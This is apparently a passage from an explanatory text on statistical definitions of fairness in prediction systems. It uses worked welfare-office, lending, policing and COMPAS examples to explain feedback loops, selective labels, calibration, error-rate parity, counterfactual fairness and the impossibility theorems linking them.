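Residents' crime reports can weaken the loop because they do not depend on where the officer goes. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight in the last example, the model's formula gives A about 46% of patrols, close to the correct 48%. But this assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate. The runaway result therefore applies more to systems that rely mainly on what patrols discover, such as drug offences, than to systems that rely on what victims report, such as burglaries.

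### Correcting the loop

Ensign and colleagues propose that police leave some of the crimes that patrols discover out of the data, omitting a larger share from districts they visit more often. Suppose the officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in A and the other 100 in B, and finds a crime on 10% of days in either place.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Days patrolled | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 10 |
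| Share of discoveries kept | 10% | 90% |
| Records added on average | 9 | 9 |

The districts now add equal numbers of records, as they should. An alternative is to keep every discovery but give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts. Survey statisticians use the same principle when some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

To test the correction, Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, a commercial policing program, using crime records from Oakland, California, and estimates of drug use there. Allocating patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 56.7% of officers to the first of two districts. The program's allocation fluctuated around that figure with the correction, but varied widely between runs and did not settle there without it.

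The correction works only if officers discover crime at its true rate. It would fail if police recorded more of the same behaviour in one district than in the other, as they can with arrests. Police must also keep patrolling both districts, because weighting cannot recover information about a place they never go. The correction also assumes that police should patrol in proportion to crime, but a force might prefer to concentrate on serious crimes or to limit how often it stops innocent people.

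### Selective labels

Many systems have a related problem called selective labels, in which they record outcomes only for the people they select. Employers learn how well someone works only after hiring them, and lenders learn whether someone repays only after making the loan. Ensign and colleagues note that courts learn whether prisoners reoffend only if they are released.

When a system's decisions determine which outcomes it observes, an overly pessimistic prediction about a group can be much harder to correct than an overly optimistic one. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 20%. Three of the ten people it has lent to in a small town defaulted, so its model predicts 30% for everyone there. The true rate is 10%. The bank will refuse every applicant from the town, so it will never see the repayments that would show the model was wrong. If only one in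 20 of its early borrowers had defaulted, the model would have predicted 5%, the bank would have kept lending, and new defaults would have corrected the estimate.

Selection can also mislead a bank about applicants it would like to accept. Suppose 200 people have identical written records. A loan officer interviews them and lends to the 100 who seem most reliable, of whom five default. Of the 100 refused, 25 would have defaulted. A model trained on the loans will predict a default rate of 5% for anyone with that record. If the bank replaces the officer with the model and lends to all 200, it should expect 30 defaults, not the ten the model predicts. Testing the model on old loans held back from training would not reveal this error, because the officer chose those borrowers too. The same problem affects predictions about defendants on bail.

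A bank can learn about the people it would normally refuse by lending small amounts to a random few of them. The bank loses money when they default, and a default may also hurt the borrower. The welfare office can learn more easily, by checking a random sample of applications. A court can hardly release dangerous defendants at random to improve its data, so researchers have to look for differences that already exist, such as cases where one judge released people another would have detained.

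## Statistical definitions of fairness

A welfare office that checked a random sample of applications could find out how often it was wrong about applicants in each group, but it would still have to decide which differences between groups were unfair. Most proposed definitions of fairness compare rates across groups, while individual fairness and counterfactual fairness concern the treatment of a single person.

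### Five comparisons between groups

Suppose the office's model uses one input, whether an applicant's pay varies from month to month. Overpayments occur in 40% of applications from people with varying pay and 10% of those from people with steady pay, regardless of where the applicant was born. The model therefore gives them scores of 0.4 and 0.1 respectively, and the office investigates everyone who scores above 0.2. People born abroad more often have varying pay, because employers are slower to offer them permanent contracts. The office tests the system by checking 1,000 applications from each group.

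| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Varying pay (score 0.4, flagged) | 200 | 500 |
| Of these, with an overpayment | 80 | 200 |
| Steady pay (score 0.1, not flagged) | 800 | 500 |
| Of these, with an overpayment | 80 | 50 |
| Base rate | 16% | 25% |

Let A be the applicant's group and S the score. D = 1 means the office flags the application, and Y = 1 means the application contains an overpayment. P(D = 1 ∣ A) is the probability of a flag given the applicant's group. Each criterion below requires a probability to be the same for both groups, and calibration also requires it to equal the score.

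| Criterion | Probability | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | P(D = 1 ∣ A) | 200/1,000 = 20% | 500/1,000 = 50% |
| Equal false positive rates | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0, A) | 120/840 = 14% | 300/750 = 40% |
| Equal false negative rates | P(D = 0 ∣ Y = 1, A) | 80/160 = 50% | 50/250 = 20% |
| Equal positive predictive value | P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, A) | 80/200 = 40% | 200/500 = 40% |
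| Calibration within groups | P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, A) = s | 40% at 0.4, 10% at 0.1 | 40% at 0.4, 10% at 0.1 |

The system has equal positive predictive value and is calibrated, but it fails the other three tests.

People born abroad could complain as a group about the selection rates, because the office holds up half of their applications and only a fifth of everyone else's. The false positive rate matters most to applicants who filled in the form correctly and had to wait anyway. People born abroad could also object to the false negative rates, because the office misses half of the overpayments to people born in the country but only a fifth of those to people born abroad. In a hospital, patients whose illness the system missed would complain about false negatives.

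Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. If only 20% of flagged applicants born abroad had been overpaid, they could object that the office was investigating them on weaker evidence than other applicants. Calibration matters to the official who reads the scores, and to anyone whose score overstates their risk. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (Miconi, 2017) contrasts a judge, who knows the prediction and wants to know how likely it is to be true, with an innocent defendant, who wants to know the chance that the system will flag them anyway.

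The names of these criteria vary. Equal selection rates are also called demographic or statistical parity. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of University of Toronto lecture notes, uses "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates, while *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses almost the same name for equal true positive rates.

Some researchers use a weaker form of calibration, in which a given score must correspond to the same outcome rate in every group but need not equal that rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in the first version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that a score of one minus the true risk would meet this definition, even though it ranks everybody in reverse order of risk. Because real scores rarely meet either form exactly, *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures the degree of miscalibration,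 using the gap in outcomes between people from different groups who have the same score.

### A perfect predictor and a careless one

If the office could foresee every overpayment, it would flag 16% of applicants born in the country and 25% of those born abroad. It would make no errors, so it would meet every criterion in the table except equal selection rates. Miconi considers perfect prediction a useful, if weak, test of a fairness measure. This result is a good reason not to judge predictions by selection rates alone. But a university might want equal admission rates if it believed its own past conduct had caused the difference in results.

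An office can also equalise selection rates by choosing badly. It could flag the 200 people with varying pay who were born in the country, and 200 people with steady pay who were born abroad. Both selection rates would be 20%, but 90% of the flagged applicants born abroad would have done nothing wrong. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) warn in *Fairness Through Awareness* that a company could deliberately pick unqualified members of a minority to justify discriminating against that minority later.

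### The postcode lender

Calibration has a different weakness. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants without using their race. Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, but more Black applicants live in postcodes with high default rates. The bank scores applicants by postcode alone and ignores everything else it knows about them.

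Suppose 10% of applicants in the north of a city default and 30% in the south. The southern figure is an average of two equal groups, one with a 5% risk and the other with a 55% risk, which the bank could tell apart by income. The bank refuses anyone with a score above 20%.

| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the north | 200 | 800 |
| Live in the south | 800 | 200 |
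| Would repay | 740 | 860 |
| Would repay, but refused by postcode | 560 (76%) | 140 (16%) |
| Would repay, but refused if the bank also used income | 180 (24%) | 45 (5%) |

The postcode scores are calibrated, since in both groups 30% of people with a score of 0.3 default. But a bank using them can turn away 400 Black southerners who are safer borrowers than the northerners it accepts. American banks once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods in much this way, a practice called redlining that is now illegal. An inexperienced bank could get the same result by failing to collect a useful input.

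Comparing false positive rates would have exposed the problem here. But the rates still differ, at 24% and 5%, even after the bank uses income and treats equally risky people alike, so the comparison cannot distinguish a discriminatory lender from a careful one.

### One threshold and two distributions of risk

The welfare office also treats equally risky people alike. Its false positive rates differ because more people born abroad have a risk above the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this infra-marginality. Error rates are averages that include people far from the threshold, so they can differ between groups even when people at the margin are treated the same.

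They illustrate the problem with defendants in Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Suppose a court wants to detain everyone with a risk above 25%. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would be to use thresholds of about 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper prints these figures the other way round, but its explanation only makes sense in this order.) The court would then detain some white defendants it considered safe to release and release some Black defendants it considered too dangerous, and any victims would mostly come from those Black defendants' own communities.

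A false positive rate can also fall without anyone receiving better treatment. If 750 more people born abroad applied to the welfare office, all with steady pay and correct forms, the rate for their group would drop from 40% to 20%, but the same 300 people would still be waiting for their money. Corbett-Davies and Goel equalised the rates in the Broward data by blurring the scores of Black defendants, which made the predictions worse. A randomly chosen reoffender then outscored a randomly chosen non-reoffender only 57% of the time, down from 76%.

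This is strong evidence against using equal false positive rates as a design target. But the case for a single threshold depends on accurate risk estimates, which arrest records may not provide, and on detention doing equal harm whoever is detained. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that detaining Black defendants might do more social harm, which could justify a different threshold for them.

### Fair to women and to Black people, but not to Black women

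The results of all these comparisons depend on which groups someone chooses to compare. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a system that selects all Black men and white women, and nobody else, from a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The system selects half of each race and half of each gender, so the disparity appears only when race and gender are considered together.

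| Selection rate | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An audit by race would find no difference, and neither would an audit by sex. Yet the system never selects a Black woman.

Kearns and colleagues therefore require approximate equality across a large collection of subgroups. For each subgroup, they multiply its share of the population by the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate. Black women make up 0.25 of the population and their gap is 0.5, so their result is 0.125. A system passes if no subgroup's result exceeds a chosen limit. This weighting gives small groups less protection, because even a large gap produces a small result when the group's share of the population is small.

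No imperfect system can treat every conceivable group equally, because the people it gets wrong themselves form a group. Kearns and colleagues therefore restrict the test to groups that a fairly simple rule can define from protected traits. Even so, 18 yes-or-no traits produce 262,144 combinations. The researchers proved that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is computationally intractable in the worst case, though ordinary machine-learning methods often find one in practice. Their training procedure alternates between finding the worst-treated subgroup and adjusting the classifier. On real data with 18 protected traits, it approximately equalised false positive rates and still produced useful predictions.

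The problem is also common in practice. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a follow-up study by Kearns and colleagues found that standard correction methods often met a fairness criterion for each trait separately but badly violated it for combinations of traits.

### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Brian Hedden avoids disputes about whether a court or a bank is fair by imagining a system that seems beyond criticism. Each person is randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. The table shows one possible arrangement, in which the coins land heads at exactly the rate on their labels.

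| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads (selection rate) | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Calibrated | Yes | Yes |

Hedden considers eleven criteria, including all five in the welfare office's table. His argument runs as follows:

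1. Predicting from the labels is perfectly fair to the people in both rooms.
2. These predictions violate every criterion on the list except calibration within groups.
3. A perfectly fair algorithm cannot violate a necessary condition of fairness.
4. Therefore none of the other ten criteria is a necessary condition of fairness.

The base rates are equal in this example, so they cannot be causing the problem. Room A has more coins whose results are easy to predict.

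Hedden does not claim that calibration is enough for fairness, and he allows that violating the other criteria may be evidence of unfairness. He also separates predictions from the decisions people base on them. If a fair prediction leads to an unjust result, the best remedy may be to change something other than the prediction. Similarly, a city could offset the effect of its congestion charge on low earners by cutting their taxes instead of redesigning the charge.

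Calibration can require an algorithm to use group membership. Suppose people's coins have no labels, but everyone knows that coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and coins in room B 30%. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for people in room A and 0.3 for people in room B. Hedden would be inclined to accept those scores and drop the requirement that an algorithm ignore group membership.

### Replies to Hedden

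Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that a coin's chance of landing heads is a property of that coin, which anyone can measure by tossing it many times. A court cannot release the same defendant repeatedly to measure their risk, so it estimates the risk from other people's behaviour. They argue that this is morally different because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. Equal error rates could therefore be necessary for fairness when predictions rest on data about others, even if they are unnecessary for coins.

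Hedden gives a partial answer in a second version of the case. He takes any algorithm whose scores match people's real probabilities of, say, defaulting on a loan, and assigns those people to rooms at random. Error rates can again differ between rooms without anyone being treated unfairly because of their room. But this version still assumes that each person's score is right, which data about other people may not establish. Hedden also acknowledges that rooms are unlike races because they have no history of oppression and do not affect how the coins land. His example shows that a gap in error rates is not unfair in itself, but a gap between races in a real system may still have an unfair cause.

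Deborah Hellman, a law professor, defended error-rate comparisons on other grounds in 2020. She argued that equal predictive accuracy bears on what an official should believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what the official does. Her preferred measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. Hedden explains that a system that errs towards caution with one group and leniency with another may be weighting the two kinds of mistake differently for each group.

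At the welfare office, this ratio is about 0.3 for people born in the country and 2 for people born abroad. Hellman treats such a difference as grounds for suspecting unfairness, not as proof of it, so the coin example does not refute her view. A suspicion of unequal weights would be mistaken here, because the office uses the same threshold for everyone. Investigating could still be worthwhile if it led the office to replace its one crude input with something better.

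*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Lily Hu, 2024) questions whether calibration deserves its special status. Its defenders say that a calibrated score means the same thing for members of different groups, but everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose that half of the 500 applicants born abroad with varying pay use an accountant, and that 20% of those with an accountant have an overpayment, compared with 60% of those without one. A score of 0.4 is then correct on average for the whole group, but too high for those with an accountant and too low for the others. An official can't tell from calibration by place of birth which figure to believe about a particular applicant. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, and Hu argues that other group comparisons face the same problem.

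One response is multicalibration, which Kearns and colleagues describe as approximate calibration across a large collection of groups. This reduces the problem, but somebody still has to choose the groups. Hu's argument undermines the idea that calibration by race or sex guarantees each person an accurate score. Calibration still matters, though, because people born abroad would have a clear grievance if their scores were consistently too high.

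Loi and Heitz take a more moderate view in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022), arguing that violating calibration is unfair in some cases and not in others, so no single example can settle the matter. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, whatever their race or sex. This principle helps to explain why people disagree. If only an actual overpayment justifies holding up a claim, people with correct forms should be equally likely to wait, which requires equal false positive rates. If varying pay is enough to justify a check, the welfare office's system already satisfies the principle.

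### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues define fairness for pairs of people instead of groups. Their definition needs a metric, d(x, y), which measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision. If M(x) is the set of probabilities of each outcome for person x, the condition is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, D can simply be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. The complaint behind this definition comes from someone who receives worse treatment than a person who is alike in every way that matters.

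The welfare office could define the distance between two applicants as the difference in their risks. Someone with varying pay and someone with steady pay would then be 0.3 apart, so their chances of a check could differ by at most 30 percentage points. The office's threshold fails this test because it makes their chances differ by 100 points. The office could comply by randomly checking 40% of people with varying pay and 10% of those with steady pay. The threshold would pass if the office treated the two kinds of applicant as completely different, with a distance of 1, while a distance of 0 would require the office to give everyone the same chance of a check.

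The difficult moral question is therefore how to choose the metric. Dwork and colleagues want the metric to be public and open to debate. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and admit that obtaining it is among the hardest parts of their approach. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking experts to judge a small sample of pairs, though no sample can guarantee fairness for every pair.

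### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues compare a person with the same person in an imagined world. A decision is fair, on their definition, if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In symbols, for someone in group a with inputs x, and for every other group a′,

P(D(a′) = 1 ∣ X = x, A = a) = P(D(a) = 1 ∣ X = x, A = a)

D(a′) is the decision that would follow if the person's group were changed to a′, along with everything that group membership causes. Background traits that do not depend on the group stay fixed. This captures the complaint of an applicant who thinks, "If I had been born here, they would have paid me."

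The calculation needs a causal model. Suppose everyone has a rank in the queue for permanent jobs, and this rank does not depend on place of birth. Employers give varying pay to the lowest-ranked 20% of people born in the country and the lowest-ranked 50% of those born abroad. The office flags all 500 applicants born abroad who have varying pay. Had they been born in the country, 200 of them (40%) would still have had varying pay and been flagged. The other 300 are flagged only because they were born abroad, so the office's system is counterfactually unfair.

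Other causal models fit the same data, so records of actual applicants cannot show which model is right. If a person's luck with employers in one world were unrelated to their luck in the other, the figure would be 20% instead of 40%.

Removing the group label can make a system fail this test. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than other drivers, so an insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge them. If a driver's preference for red equals their aggression, plus 1 for members of that race, an insurer that knows the driver's race can subtract the 1 to work out their aggression.

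Even a perfect predictor can fail to meet the definition of counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues describe a case where prejudiced employers turn away qualified people, who then default on their loans because they have no job. A bank that foresaw every default would refuse some people who would have repaid had they belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues see ruling out such a predictor as a way to stop past injustice from determining new decisions, but those who think a perfect predictor must be fair will see it as a flaw in the definition.

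The definition can be extremely demanding. In the job-queue model, an applicant born in the country with varying pay would also have had varying pay if born abroad, so the office must give both versions of the person the same chance of a check. For someone born abroad with varying pay, that chance must also equal a weighted average of the chances for people born in the country, with 40% of the weight on those with varying pay and 60% on those with steady pay. Both conditions can hold only if everyone has the same chance of a check. In the 2023 rewrite of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove a similar result for college admissions, where one prominent definition would force a college to admit all applicants with equal probability.

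If the office could observe the rank itself, it could do better by flagging the lowest-ranked 20% of each group, which would also equalise selection rates. The University of Toronto notes conclude that a strict application of counterfactual fairness essentially amounts to demographic parity, but *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that equivalence. Equal selection rates do not guarantee counterfactual fairness. For example, the office could equalise them by flagging the lowest-ranked fifth of people born in the country and the highest-ranked fifth of those born abroad, but many decisions would then depend on where the person was born.

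### What it means to change a person's race

We can fairly easily imagine that somebody was born in another country, but changing a person's race is harder to make sense of. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite the statisticians' maxim "no causation without manipulation", which means that something counts as a cause only if an experiment could, at least in principle, change it. They add that anyone who treats race as a cause must specify what changing it involves.

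If a counterfactual test of fairness changes only the race or sex box on an application form, any system that ignores the box will pass. If the person's ancestry, neighbourhood, schooling and treatment by the police change too, it is unclear in what sense they are still the same person. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2020 that such social facts are part of what it is to belong to a race or sex, not separate effects of it. On this view, nobody can change a person's race while holding all these facts fixed. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that users of the test must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one.

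Experimenters can avoid much of this difficulty by changing only how a decision-maker perceives a person's race, as in the résumé tests that vary only the name. That change has a clear meaning, and anyone can repeat the test. But the test detects only discrimination at the moment of decision, so it would miss the effect of a worse school on the qualifications the résumé lists.

Path-specific fairness permits some effects of race and forbids others. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of a college that considers test scores. Race may affect applicants' educational opportunities, which affect both their preparation and how much test coaching they get. The college might accept differences due to preparation but not those due to coaching. To apply this rule, it would need to know how much of each score came from coaching. It would also have to explain to applicants from poor schools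 why their weaker preparation should count against them.

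## Why the definitions conflict

At the welfare office, flags were correct equally often for both groups, but the error rates differed. In 2016, in response to a public argument about the court risk tool COMPAS, several teams of researchers proved that even a better model can make all these rates equal across groups only in special cases.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters had used a public records request to get the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and then checked which of them were arrested again.

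COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe, labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. These are the results for Black and white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
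|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants medium or high risk. Northpointe replied that the scores predicted about equally well for both groups, since similar shares of higher-scoring Black and white defendants went on to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that COMPAS passed this test at the relevant cut-offs and that its scores were approximately calibrated.

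Both sides had their figures right, but ordinary language blurs the difference between what they measured. The claim that "COMPAS wrongly rates Black people as risky more often" is true among people who did not reoffend. But among people with a medium or high score, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so by that measure COMPAS was wrong about white people slightly more often.

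Chouldechova found large gaps in both error rates even when she counted only scores of 8 or more as "risky", a higher threshold than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low.

### How unequal base rates create the gap

Chouldechova showed that some gap was unavoidable. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p have the outcome. The system correctly flags Np × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If a share PPV of all flags are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one, so the number of false positives is

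Np × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing this by the N(1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any system and any group. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a court assesses 1,000 defendants from each of two groups, with a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both.

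| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Rightly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17.1% |

The first group has more reoffenders to catch. For flags to be equally reliable in both groups, the first group must also have more wrong flags, spread over fewer people who do not reoffend.

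The court can choose which measures differ between the groups, but it cannot make them all equal. It could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17.1% by flagging fewer people, but if 60% of flags were still correct, it would miss 74% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 40% of the other's. If it instead set the false positive and false negative rates at 40% in both groups, a flag would be correct 60% of the time in the first group and 39% of the time in the second. Equal error rates make a flag equally strong evidence in both groups, but a flagged person's chance of reoffending also depends on the group's overall reoffending rate, which is higher in the first group.

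For COMPAS, p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With equal positive predictive values and false negative rates, the Black false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders. The base rates therefore made some inequality unavoidable, but they did not determine the size of the gap that ProPublica found.

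### A theorem about scores

Chouldechova's formula concerns flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
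3. People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if perfect prediction is possible or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof is short. If 100 people have a calibrated score of 0.3, their scores add up to 30, and 30 of them have the outcome. Across a whole group, the scores therefore add up to the number of people with the outcome, and the average score equals the base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Then

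(1 − p)x + py = p, so y = 1 − [(1 − p)/p]x

For a base rate of 50% this is the line y = 1 − x, and for 30% it is y = 1 − (7/3)x. The second and third conditions require x and y to be the same for both groups, but these lines meet only where x = 0 and y = 1. At that point everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two lines are the same and the conditions no longer conflict.

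Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but do not guarantee it. In Hedden's example of the coins and rooms, the base rates were equal and the error rates still differed. A court could meet all three by giving every defendant the shared base rate as a score, but that score would be useless for telling defendants apart.

The proof holds for any method of scoring, so it applies equally to a judge's estimates and to a system that uses race as an input. The philosopher Robert Long (2020) notes in *Fairness in machine learning* that the psychologists Hunter and Schmidt had already described the conflict in 1976, when they compared definitions of bias in testing.

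Other pairs of criteria conflict too. For example, calibrated scores cannot have the same average in two groups whose base rates differ, because each group's average equals its base rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that when base rates differ, removing all information about group membership from the data, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything that could help predict the outcome.

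Calibrated scores can still lead to decisions with equal error rates. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, a blog post, gives an example with 50 people in each group, of whom 40 have the outcome in the first group and 10 in the second. The system flags everyone with the outcome and a fifth of those without it, so the error rates are equal. In the first group, 40 of the 42 people flagged have the outcome (95%), compared with 10 of 18 in the second (56%). If the system gives flagged people a score of 0.95 in the first group and 0.56 in the second, and everyone else 0, the scores are calibrated. The positive predictive values still differ, as Chouldechova's formula requires. The post adds that real data will rarely allow this exactly, because the system would have to separate people equally well in both groups at the chosen thresholds.

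### Equalising one error rate

A court could settle for calibration and one of the two balance conditions. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) that this is often possible, but that it requires making predictions less accurate for one group.

Suppose the base rates are again 50% and 30%, and people who would not reoffend score 0.2 on average in the first group and 0.1 in the second. The court wants these averages to match but cannot improve its predictions for the first group, so it picks half of the second group at random, ignores their files and gives each of them a score of 0.3, that group's base rate.

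| Average score | First group | Second group, before | Second group, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would not reoffend | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Would reoffend | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The scores are still calibrated, and people who would not reoffend now have the same average score in both groups. But nobody in the first group is better off, and the court has less information about people in the second.

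Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other method can do better unless the court starts with better predictions. They still found the method "fundamentally unsatisfactory", because many people would object to a coin toss deciding whether a court or a hospital used what it knew about them. They advised practitioners to choose either calibration or equal error rates rather than a weakened version of both. The coin toss would also have failed if the first group's average had been above 0.3, because the court could not have matched it even by ignoring every file in the second group.

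### How close a system can get

Few people would call a system unfair because its error rates for two groups were 20% and 21%. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) therefore allowed small gaps between groups. With a margin of five percentage points, they found many combinations of rates that roughly equalised false positives, false negatives and positive predictive value, even where base rates differed by 10 or sometimes 20 points.

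With the base rates in the COMPAS data, the gaps between Black and white defendants on all three measures could be within five points. For example, if the positive predictive value were 65% for Black defendants and 60% for white defendants, and the false negative rates were 50% and 45%, the false positive rates would be 28.5% and 23.8%. But COMPAS missed only 28% of Black reoffenders. To get near these figures with the existing scores, a court would have to raise the threshold for Black defendants until it missed about half of Black reoffenders. It would then be treating Black and white defendants with the same score differently.

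Bell and colleagues also tested 32 combinations of outcome and protected trait in five real datasets, including exam results from Ukraine and loans from Taiwan. For 29 of them, they found a way to select people that kept all three gaps small. One of the three failures involved Ukrainian students taking a German exam, where the base rates were 27% in rural areas and 9% in towns.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the program that built the lists had access to everyone's outcome. It showed that suitable lists existed, but Bell and colleagues leave open whether a model could find them in advance. A margin in percentage points is also lenient when rates are low. False positive rates of 1% and 6% would pass, although people in one group would be six times as likely to suffer the error.

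Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that the conflict fades only gradually. As the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, a score can stay within them only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* makes the relationship exact for scores that are calibrated across the whole population:

weighted sum of gaps = mean squared error × [P(first group ∣ Y = 1) − P(first group ∣ Y = 0)]

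The gaps on the left are departures from the theorem's three conditions. Suppose the groups are equal in size and have base rates of 50% and 30%. The first group then makes up 62.5% of people with the outcome and 41.7% of those without it, so the bracket is about 0.21. If the mean squared error is 0.2, the gaps must add up to about 0.042, and halving the error halves that total.

More accurate predictions therefore ease the conflict. When the researchers applied common correction methods to the COMPAS data, reducing one gap tended to widen another, and the total gap grew because the predictions became less accurate. However, a small total does not prove fairness, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

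The same paper shows that the conflict need not arise when the outcome is an amount instead of a yes or no. Suppose people's outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model knows only whether each person is above or below a half, so it predicts 0.75 for those above and 0.25 for those below. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half both groups have the same spread of outcomes. The predictions are then calibrated for both groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same prediction, even though the groups' average outcomes differ and the predictions are far from perfect.

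### From the theorem to "no system can be fair"

It is tempting to draw a larger conclusion from the theorem:

1. Outside the two exceptions, no score can meet all three conditions.
2. A fair score must meet all three.
3. Therefore, outside the two exceptions, no score can be fair.

Only the first premise is mathematical. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that almost any set of scores is open to some natural criticism, but they did not say which criticism should take priority. ProPublica went further in a follow-up article. According to Long, it called bias inevitable and described calibrated algorithms as both fair and unfair.

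Long rejects the second premise. He imagines a teacher marking two classes whose papers deserve either an A or a B. When the teacher gives a B, that grade is correct 80% of the time in both classes.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given wrongly | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers marked B | 10% | 40% |

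Filbert, a student in Class 2, deserved an A and got a B. He can complain about the mistake, but Long argues that he has no complaint about how the teacher treated his class. The teacher would have marked his paper the same way in Class 1, so he has no reason to wish he had been there. Long concludes that a gap does not make a procedure unfair to a group if it gives nobody in that group a reason to prefer being in the other one.

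The argument works if the same paper would get the same mark in either class, and the A papers in Class 2 happened to look more like B papers. But the table could look the same if the teacher leaned towards a B in Class 2 because most of its students deserved one. In that case, Filbert would have good reason to prefer Class 1. So we cannot tell from the figures alone whether his complaint is sound, even knowing that Bs are equally reliable in both classes. COMPAS does not use race as an input, which makes it more like a teacher who marks the same paper the same way in both classes, though its inputs may still be related to race.

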